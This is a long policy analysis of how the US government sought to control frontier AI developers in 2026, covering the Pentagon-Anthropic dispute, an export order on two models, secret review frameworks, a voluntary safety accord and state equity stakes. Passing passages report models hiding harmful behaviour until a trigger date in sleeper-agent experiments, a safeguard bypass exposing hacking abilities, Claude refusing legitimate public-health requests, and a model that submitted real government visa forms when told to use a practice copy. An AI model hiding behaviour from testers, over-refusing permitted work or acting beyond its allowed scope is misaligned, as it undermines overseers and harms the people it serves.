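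The Pentagon also worried, reasonably, that a developer could build its own moral views into a model. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem, though nobody suggested that Anthropic had caused it on purpose. Lin noted that the Pentagon tested each model before using it and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which models hid harmful behaviour until a certain date, suggest that testing could miss deliberate sabotage. However, any developer could sabotage a model in this way, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models. Excluding one supplier after a public argument therefore does little to reduce the danger that suppliers cannot be trusted.

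Anthropic argues that a seller may decline to supply a product for uses it considers unsafe. An aircraft manufacturer can refuse to approve a plane for loads it has not tested, even if the air force wants to carry them. Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude failed, stated its limits in advance and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. It acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation.

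This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude might make a fatal mistake, a concern that better models could one day remove. It objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might be too effective at it. That is a political and moral judgment on which engineers have no special authority, though a private company is still entitled to make it.

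If the Pentagon will not accept Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude and Anthropic will not drop them, the Pentagon can buy from another company. Neither side's argument justifies stopping a manufacturer that supplies boots to the military from using Claude.

### What rivals accepted

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he had other suppliers. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In April The Information reported that Google had also agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose.

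OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's concerns but had found another way to address them. Its contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI said that existing law and Pentagon policy ruled out mass domestic surveillance and some uses in autonomous weapons. The company would run its models in the cloud with its own safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff. After criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance of Americans. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

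Amodei runs a competitor to OpenAI, so he had reasons to be harsh. OpenAI's approach could be stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because a company that runs its own safety software may be able to detect or block a forbidden use, while Anthropic had only a promise. But protections that depend on existing law and policy weaken if the government changes the policy or interprets the law more broadly. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's safeguards would block, because OpenAI has published only parts of the contract.

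These agreements weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. The Pentagon would still have needed months to replace Claude on classified networks, but it no longer had to fear having no replacement. If all four developers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to compel the companies to cooperate. But competitors that agree on terms among themselves risk breaking antitrust law, and each developer could expect to win the business of any other that held out. Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed briefs supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

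Anthropic regained some of its bargaining power in April, when it announced Mythos Preview. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on the model. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the NSA had begun using it despite being part of the Pentagon. The government wanted a model that no rival could yet match, despite what it had said about the company's loyalty.

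Anthropic could also afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from private customers and it could pay for lawsuits in two courts. A start-up that sold mainly to the military might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms by the Friday deadline, and the public might never have learned that it had objected.

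## Export orders, pre-release review and voluntary agreements

Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else after it turned down the Pentagon's terms. An export order is harder to refuse because it can make sales to a company's other customers illegal. Between June and October 2026, without new legislation, the Trump administration used one against Anthropic and asked developers for early access to their models and for signed promises about safety.

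### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Until June, government tests of unreleased models depended on agreements with individual companies. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. President Trump postponed a broader order that month and signed it on 2 June. The final order allowed 30 days for reviewing a model, down from 90 in an earlier version (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

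An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself impose new duties on private companies. Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a review that developers could join voluntarily. The review applies to any "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Officials measure a model's cyber abilities in a classified testing process and compare them with a threshold. Under the order's wording, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

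A developer can ask for a decision on whether a model is covered while still building it. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no date for public release. If a developer handed over a model on 1 September, trusted partners could have it on 1 October. If they then needed a month to repair their systems, the public would get it in November.

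Early access could do a lot of good. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence. Few of these institutions could negotiate early access themselves. But the NSA, which judges a model's hacking ability, also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own uses for the model. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but doesn't specify them.

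Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still demand an export licence. Section 5(c) rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so developers could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for 60 days or refused to review a small developer's model.

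In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) find no penalty for companies that do not take part, but warn that these companies may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status. They consider the American approach lighter than the European Union's binding rules. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, but they think its role is more firmly established.

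### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials presented the review framework to leading AI companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The public had still not seen it on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

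Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from leaks. By these accounts, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Officials from across the administration, instead of a single agency, run the review. They asked only for models that are nearly ready to launch.

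By that stage, a developer's staff may have been using the model for months. During the review, the framework reportedly requires the model to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed records of access and limits on employees' use. This would be a rare government restriction on internal deployment. It could also deprive a developer of the use of its best model for up to 30 days, on top of a month's lost sales. A developer could avoid these losses by not submitting a model it planned to use only internally.

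*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework also exempts models with published weights. This is backwards for security, because a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. But the exemption probably makes little difference to the strongest open models, because their Chinese developers are unlikely to submit anything to the NSA. The exemption spares smaller American companies some delay, although several told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

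The main objection to the framework's secrecy, in the words of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." In a letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress needed to see the rules before writing its own. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) likewise argues that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the framework. A start-up that has not read it cannot tell investors whether its next model will face a month's delay.

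Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and Conner also uses the term. It is not a licensing regime in law, because developers may release models without any review. Whether they would do so depends on how the government might respond, and by August they had all seen what happened to Anthropic.

### Eighteen days in June

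Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Soon afterwards, a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. According to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the method gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

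On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic described the weaknesses as minor and common to other AI models. The company had an obvious interest in playing them down, but outsiders could not judge its claim because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence. If Anthropic was right, the order removed one source of the danger while others remained available.

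On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model's use by a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, the model the public had been using. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

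### Why the order was legally new

Commerce usually controls exports through published rules that list products and destinations. An is-informed letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, such as sales of chip-making machines to a certain Chinese factory. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, and that broader public restrictions often follow. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so a company will normally obey a letter even if it thinks the letter is unlawful.

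The June letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows Commerce to do so by informing a person that a licence is required, which helps the government's case. But the Act calls for agencies to identify those technologies through a process that includes public comment, and a private letter gives the public no chance to comment.

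The letter also relied on a military intelligence regulation, which lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for this concern. However, the letter also covered a nurse in Denmark and a bank in Japan, and the firm calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

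Treating remote use of a model as an export was also new. Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The model processes the request on a server in Virginia and returns the summary, but its weights never leave Virginia. Commerce's export bureau had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software this way is not an export, so long as the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions when building their cloud businesses, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

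The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, covered only model weights. The export regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, before today's AI existed.

The government has a good practical reason to control remote use. A foreign intelligence officer who can question Mythos 5 at length gets much of what a stolen copy would provide, including working attack code. But an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, even if a wider power would be sensible.

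The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items. It is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips through the cloud. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think Commerce lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists. Even if the bill passes, courts may still have to decide whether an AI model is a controlled item and whether a private letter can cover every foreigner.

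Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, partly on the grounds that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Such cases are difficult because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. Anthropic used that law successfully against one of its supply chain risk designations. Someone challenging an export order generally has to show that it violates the Constitution or that Commerce clearly exceeded its powers. The order's withdrawal on 30 June also allowed the government to argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

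If Commerce has read the law correctly, its power extends well beyond two models. Mayer Brown points out that any company selling AI over the internet might need licences for foreign customers and for foreign staff who maintain its systems. On a narrower reading, Commerce may have been concerned only with models that can produce cyber weapons. Companies have to guess which reading officials will adopt next time.

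### Requests with an order behind them

On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the order on Anthropic, another developer announced its next generation of models. According to Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, the developer had shown the government what the models could do. At the government's request, it released them first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a "short-term step" towards wider release and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process.

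No law required the company to agree, and officials had not yet finished the review framework. But the company had just seen an order take a competitor's best models off the market. If, for example, a limited release would cost it $100 million and an export order would cost $2 billion, it would do better to agree if it thought refusing carried more than a 5% chance of an order (100 million ÷ 2 billion), even if it was sure of eventually winning in court. It may also have wanted to keep criminals from using its new model in attacks.

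In October Emil Michael, the senior Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, openly vowed to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*). Export law exists to keep dangerous technology from adversaries. If Commerce used it to punish a company for not cooperating, Michael's words would help that company argue in court that the government had an improper motive, much as Pete Hegseth's posts had helped Anthropic.

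Just Security reports speculation that Commerce singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Officials also asked the other developer to limit its models, which is some evidence against this, but they gave Anthropic an order rather than a request. An innocent explanation for the difference is that Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to everyone, while the other developer had not yet launched. Commerce could have settled the matter by publishing its reasons.

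### The White House accord

The executive order mainly concerned who gets a model first. In September the White House turned to how developers manage their models internally. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

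Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of protection in the two-page text:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
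- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

These measures fit the failures of 2026 fairly well. An internal audit team might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and a board committee with its own source of information might have asked why OpenAI resumed those tests. The accord covers training, so it also applies to models that a company never releases, which the August framework largely leaves out.

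The board committee is the weakest layer of oversight at a company with a controlling founder. Any directors on xAI's oversight committee, for example, would depend on Musk for their seats. An outside auditor is similarly dependent if managers choose and pay it, since they can hire a more agreeable one the following year.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and no court can enforce it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary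 safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Other laws might make the promises partly enforceable. A listed company that told investors it had an independent auditor when it did not could face a claim for securities fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Both depend on a false statement, so a company that did little and said nothing about it would be fairly safe.

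A political donation also gives critics reason to doubt the accord. The Straits Times notes that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. This does not prove that OpenAI bought lenient terms, but the public has little way to rule that out when officials negotiate privately with their own supporters and produce unenforceable promises.

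### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is its chair, and Michael is a vice chair. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can recommend measures and press companies to act, but only agencies with their own legal powers can issue orders.

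The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton also runs a working group with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on the September accord.

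The task force's first case involved a model that Anthropic had told to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

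The task force responded by telling all developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". No law punished late reporting, but companies knew several of the agencies involved could hurt them in other ways. The demand also does nothing about incidents a company fails to notice. Anthropic's model filed its first application in May, and the public learned of it in October.

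Michael is designing the system through which companies will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. By mid-November the task force was also urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

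Limiting liability is sensible, because people hide mistakes when reporting them brings punishment. American aviation goes further by letting pilots report errors confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator also usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI companies, however, are to report through a system built by Michael, who wrote the case for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and has threatened uncooperative developers with export controls. A company's lawyers may well advise it to tell him as little as possible. NIST would be a better recipient because it does not buy weapons or negotiate military contracts.

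### Speed, secrecy and favouritism

The main argument for this style of control is speed. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's release, and Congress could not have passed a law in that time. If the method of bypassing the safeguards was as dangerous as officials feared, even a week's delay could have let criminals attack hospitals or power companies. Officials could also adjust the order as they learned more, and they ended it without having to repeal a law.

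Commerce's haste also made the order broader than it needed to be. The department wanted to stop foreigners from using the models, but it also cut off the American security teams who were using them for defence. Anthropic could have told officials within a day that it had no way to sort users by nationality. Officials could then have asked the company to disable the models' strongest hacking abilities for everyone and leave the rest of the service running, if that was technically possible.

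Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct. A hospital that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could not know what the danger was, when the service might return or whether it should avoid similar models from other companies. When Commerce withdrew the order, researchers could not check whether Anthropic had fixed the weakness. Just Security argued in June that Commerce should publish the nature of the threat, the steps Anthropic had to take and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. Commerce could have published this without explaining how to carry out the bypass.

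Officials who act case by case can also treat similar companies differently. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and officials send a friendly request to delay launch by a week to the one that donated to the president's allies, but an is-informed letter to the one that criticised the administration. Without a published threshold, the critic cannot show that its model was no more dangerous than the donor's, and neither the company nor the public can tell whether officials acted in good faith.

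An official who decides which companies may become trusted partners, or when a review ends, could also hint that a developer should first drop its ban on surveillance. The developer might agree, leaving no written order for a court or journalist to examine. In the other direction, a few large companies could help write a secret rulebook that suits them and keeps out competitors. A published rule makes both kinds of bargain harder, because outsiders can compare what officials did with what the rule required.

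### What a statute would add

Congress already has drafts to work from. On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, two House members, one from each party, circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), it would also require outside audits and incident reports. These requirements would make mandatory much of what is voluntary under the White House accord. Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian body in charge of overseeing frontier models. She told Nolan that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

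A statute could also keep the speed of June's order while removing some of its faults. If such a statute had been in force on 12 June, Commerce could still have suspended the dangerous functions that evening, but it would have had to show Anthropic the evidence and let it reply within, say, three days. The testing centre would have tried the same bypass on rival models, and any restriction would have applied to every model that failed. A judge with a security clearance would have heard any appeal. The order would have lapsed after 14 days unless Commerce proved that the danger remained, and the public would have received a summary.

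Amodei's call for legislation shows that Anthropic would accept some binding rules. The company would still benefit from influencing the details, and Congress should not simply adopt whatever process the largest developers prefer.

Commerce could make some of these improvements without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical abilities worry them, they could publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary export-control category for newly sensitive items. Every developer would then face the same threshold. Controls in this category normally expire after a year unless Commerce extends them or moves the item to a permanent category, so officials have to review them. But publishing a control would not settle whether Commerce may regulate remote use.

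Legislation has drawbacks too. A threshold written into law in 2027 could be useless by 2028, but Congress can let a civilian agency update it after public notice. A developer that knew the exact test might also train a model to score just below the threshold, so the agency could publish the abilities it tests for and keep the questions secret. Large companies would lobby over the bill's details, but their smaller competitors could at least read it and object.

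A new review process would also have to limit the government's existing export powers. Trump's order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, but ten days later Commerce imposed one under a different law. If Congress created a careful review for frontier models but left the 2018 export law unchanged, a developer could pass the review and still receive a private letter imposing a licensing requirement.

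## Government ownership and compulsion in the United States and China

Export orders and safety reviews can stop an AI company from doing something, but its owners and managers still run it. A government that wants more control can take shares in the company, demand a veto, decide who else may invest, or order the company to work for it. The table ranks the main instruments available in the United States from least to most control.

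| Instrument | Legal basis | What the state gains | What it must pay or prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive shareholding | A purchase, grant agreement or gift; no general statute | A share of future profits and some informal influence | The price of the shares, unless the company gives them away |
| Golden share | An agreement with the company | A veto over named decisions, sometimes with a board seat | Little money, but it needs something to bargain with |
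| Foreign investment review | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act | Power to block an investor or impose conditions | Credible evidence that the investor might harm national security |
| Compelled contract | Title I of the same Act | First place in the queue for a company's products | The normal price, and a link to national defence |
| Direct operation | A new act of Congress | Control of every decision | Fair compensation to the owners |

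### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

In 2025, OpenAI privately suggested giving the US government some of its shares. The idea became public in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half of the largest AI companies, and President Trump told reporters that a partnership with the American public would be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Trump expected Americans to like AI better if they profited from it.

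In July, The Irish Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake, and that it hoped other developers would give up similar stakes (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's funding round in March. That is about $125 for each person in the United States.

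Officials had not agreed on what to do with the shares. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a state-owned investment fund. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that AI companies were unlikely to pay normal dividends "for a very long time". Until they did, the public could get cash only if someone sold the shares.

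Executives at Microsoft and Meta showed little interest in the idea, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. There is no public record of any developer transferring shares since.

Altman said the offer was meant to share the gains from AI. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, suspects that OpenAI wanted to show investors that the government would help it win contracts and stay in business. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation. All three motives could be real, but the last two would make the gift a bad deal for the public.

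A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says an independent commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public.

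*An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, points out that companies would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 for the public to own half of it. If the tax were instead half of the existing shares, the company would issue 50 and the public would own a third.

Even half of the shares might not give the commission control. Anthropic's founder share always carries 50.1% of the general votes, so a fund with half of the ordinary voting shares would have only about 25%. At OpenAI, the Foundation would still appoint the board. The commission could reliably block a decision only if the law overrode these arrangements. Roll Call gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress, and a Democratic Congress would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

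### Intel as a precedent

The US government already owns a large stake in Intel, the chip maker. In August 2025 it received 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Intel had already won under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories. Earlier that month, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. By April 2026 the stake was worth about $36 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026).

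The holding gives the state almost no formal control over Intel, since the government has no board seat and must vote with the board on most matters. But Mallaby recounts that Lutnick called technology executives, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Those executives needed favourable decisions from Lutnick's department, for example on tariffs and export licences.

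In March 2026, Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued, claiming that Intel's directors breached their fiduciary duties by giving the government $11 billion of stock for nothing meaningful in return, after what the complaint calls extortionary threats (The D&O Diary, *Intel derivative suit tests governance implications of government equity stakes*, 2026). In April, the Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware's business court to a federal court (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026). If Paisner wins, directors of an AI company would find it easier to refuse a similar demand, because accepting could expose them to a lawsuit.

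The Council on Foreign Relations had counted 30 announced federal investments of this kind by mid-2026, worth $26.7 billion, with no single law authorising them. The government took much larger stakes in the 2008 financial crisis, including about 60% of General Motors, but Congress had approved the rescue money. The government sold its last General Motors shares in 2013, while nobody has set a date for selling the Intel shares.

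### Golden shares

A golden share gives its holder special rights, such as a veto or a board seat, regardless of how much of the company they own. The US government got a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the steelmaker for about $14.9 billion. The share pays no dividend. It lets the government appoint a director and veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad and closing plants. While Trump is in office, he or someone he designates holds the veto. Afterwards it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

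The veto had an effect within months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company reversed its decision. The golden share cost the government nothing, but it let the government change a business decision, which its far more valuable stake in Intel gives it no formal right to do.

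A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto a foreign takeover or the storage of model weights abroad, which would be reasonable uses. But a badly drafted share might also cover "changes to terms of service", and officials could then stop the developer from forbidding mass surveillance. The agreement should therefore list the decisions the government can veto, and the government should publish each veto.

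The government could demand a golden share in U.S. Steel because Nippon Steel needed permission to buy the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have no foreign buyer awaiting approval. To get a golden share in either, the government would need a new law, the company's consent or control over some other approval the company needs. Bargaining over an approval is the most dangerous of these, because officials could offer to end a safety review in return for a permanent veto.

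### Foreign investors and Gulf money

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It can also review smaller investments in companies with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. A full review normally takes up to 90 days. The committee can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or order an investor to sell.

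To do so, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens national security. Courts cannot review that finding, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the investor is entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The committee's powers are part of the Defense Production Act but do not expire with the rest of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

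Funds controlled by Gulf governments have invested in several leading American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought xAI, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares.

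These are minority stakes, and none of the three investors is known to have a board seat at a developer. An investor with a small stake and no access to technical secrets is largely outside the committee's jurisdiction. Its influence comes mainly from what it can offer in future. Gulf states can provide cheap energy and the enormous sums that developers need for computing. For example, OpenAI is helping to build a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. If a model's weights were stored there, the local government's promises about security would matter more than its votes as a shareholder.

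Anthropic had earlier been more cautious about Gulf money. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, though an Abu Dhabi fund bought the largest part. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei said that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but that Anthropic would find it hard to stay at the frontier without it.

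Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the committee had made a fund belonging to Saudi Arabia's state oil company sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Altman had also backed. But the people who run these reviews work for the president, who may have interests of his own. In 2025 MGX paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company, World Liberty Financial. That does not prove that MGX received favourable treatment, but the reviews would be easier to trust if career officials led them and Congress received a report on each large investment by a foreign state.

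### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fill it first. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a briefing by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that agencies do this with rated orders, which take precedence over unrated work. If a developer could answer 100 million requests a day and a rated order needed 10 million, its other customers would share the remaining 90 million. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, and its managers could face a year in prison.

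The president must consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential, and that the government could not otherwise get enough of it without causing significant disruption. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes this second finding as a condition for using the priority powers in general. If so, a priority order for an AI model would require the finding, which would be hard to make while several companies sell close substitutes.

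The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic raised the harder question of whether the government can compel a developer to supply a model without its usage limits. No court has answered it. Such an order could take three forms, which the law treats differently.

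The government would find it easiest to order an existing model on the company's usual terms. Anthropic was already selling Claude to the Pentagon, so it would have had few grounds to refuse.

An order for the same model without the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would be more doubtful. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the phrase covers only commercial matters such as price and delivery, or Commerce could use its power under the regulations to direct the company to accept the order. A judge would then have to decide whether Congress meant a law about industrial supply to override a seller's restrictions on use.

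Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would be the most difficult. The regulations also let a supplier reject orders for items it does not supply or services it does not perform. The government could point out that Anthropic had already adapted Claude for national security work, but adapting a model by agreement is different from removing safeguards the company considers essential. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will say. Even if the government won, it could not make individual engineers stay and do the work, and it could not be sure that reluctant engineers had done it well.

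Another exception could protect models that a company uses only internally. A supplier may reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the previous two years. Anthropic might therefore be able to reject a government order for Model 2, its unreleased system, unless Commerce directed otherwise.

The government might use the Act more effectively on computing power. It could give a military project priority access to a cloud company's chips, which are a standard industrial product. A developer that rents those chips could then lose capacity without receiving an order itself.

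Congress is considering limits on these powers. A bill that passed the House Financial Services Committee 41–0 in April 2026 would allow rated orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents can easily declare national emergencies, so the limit would restrain them less than it appears to. The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Most of it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and it was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft of the stopgap spending law included another extension.

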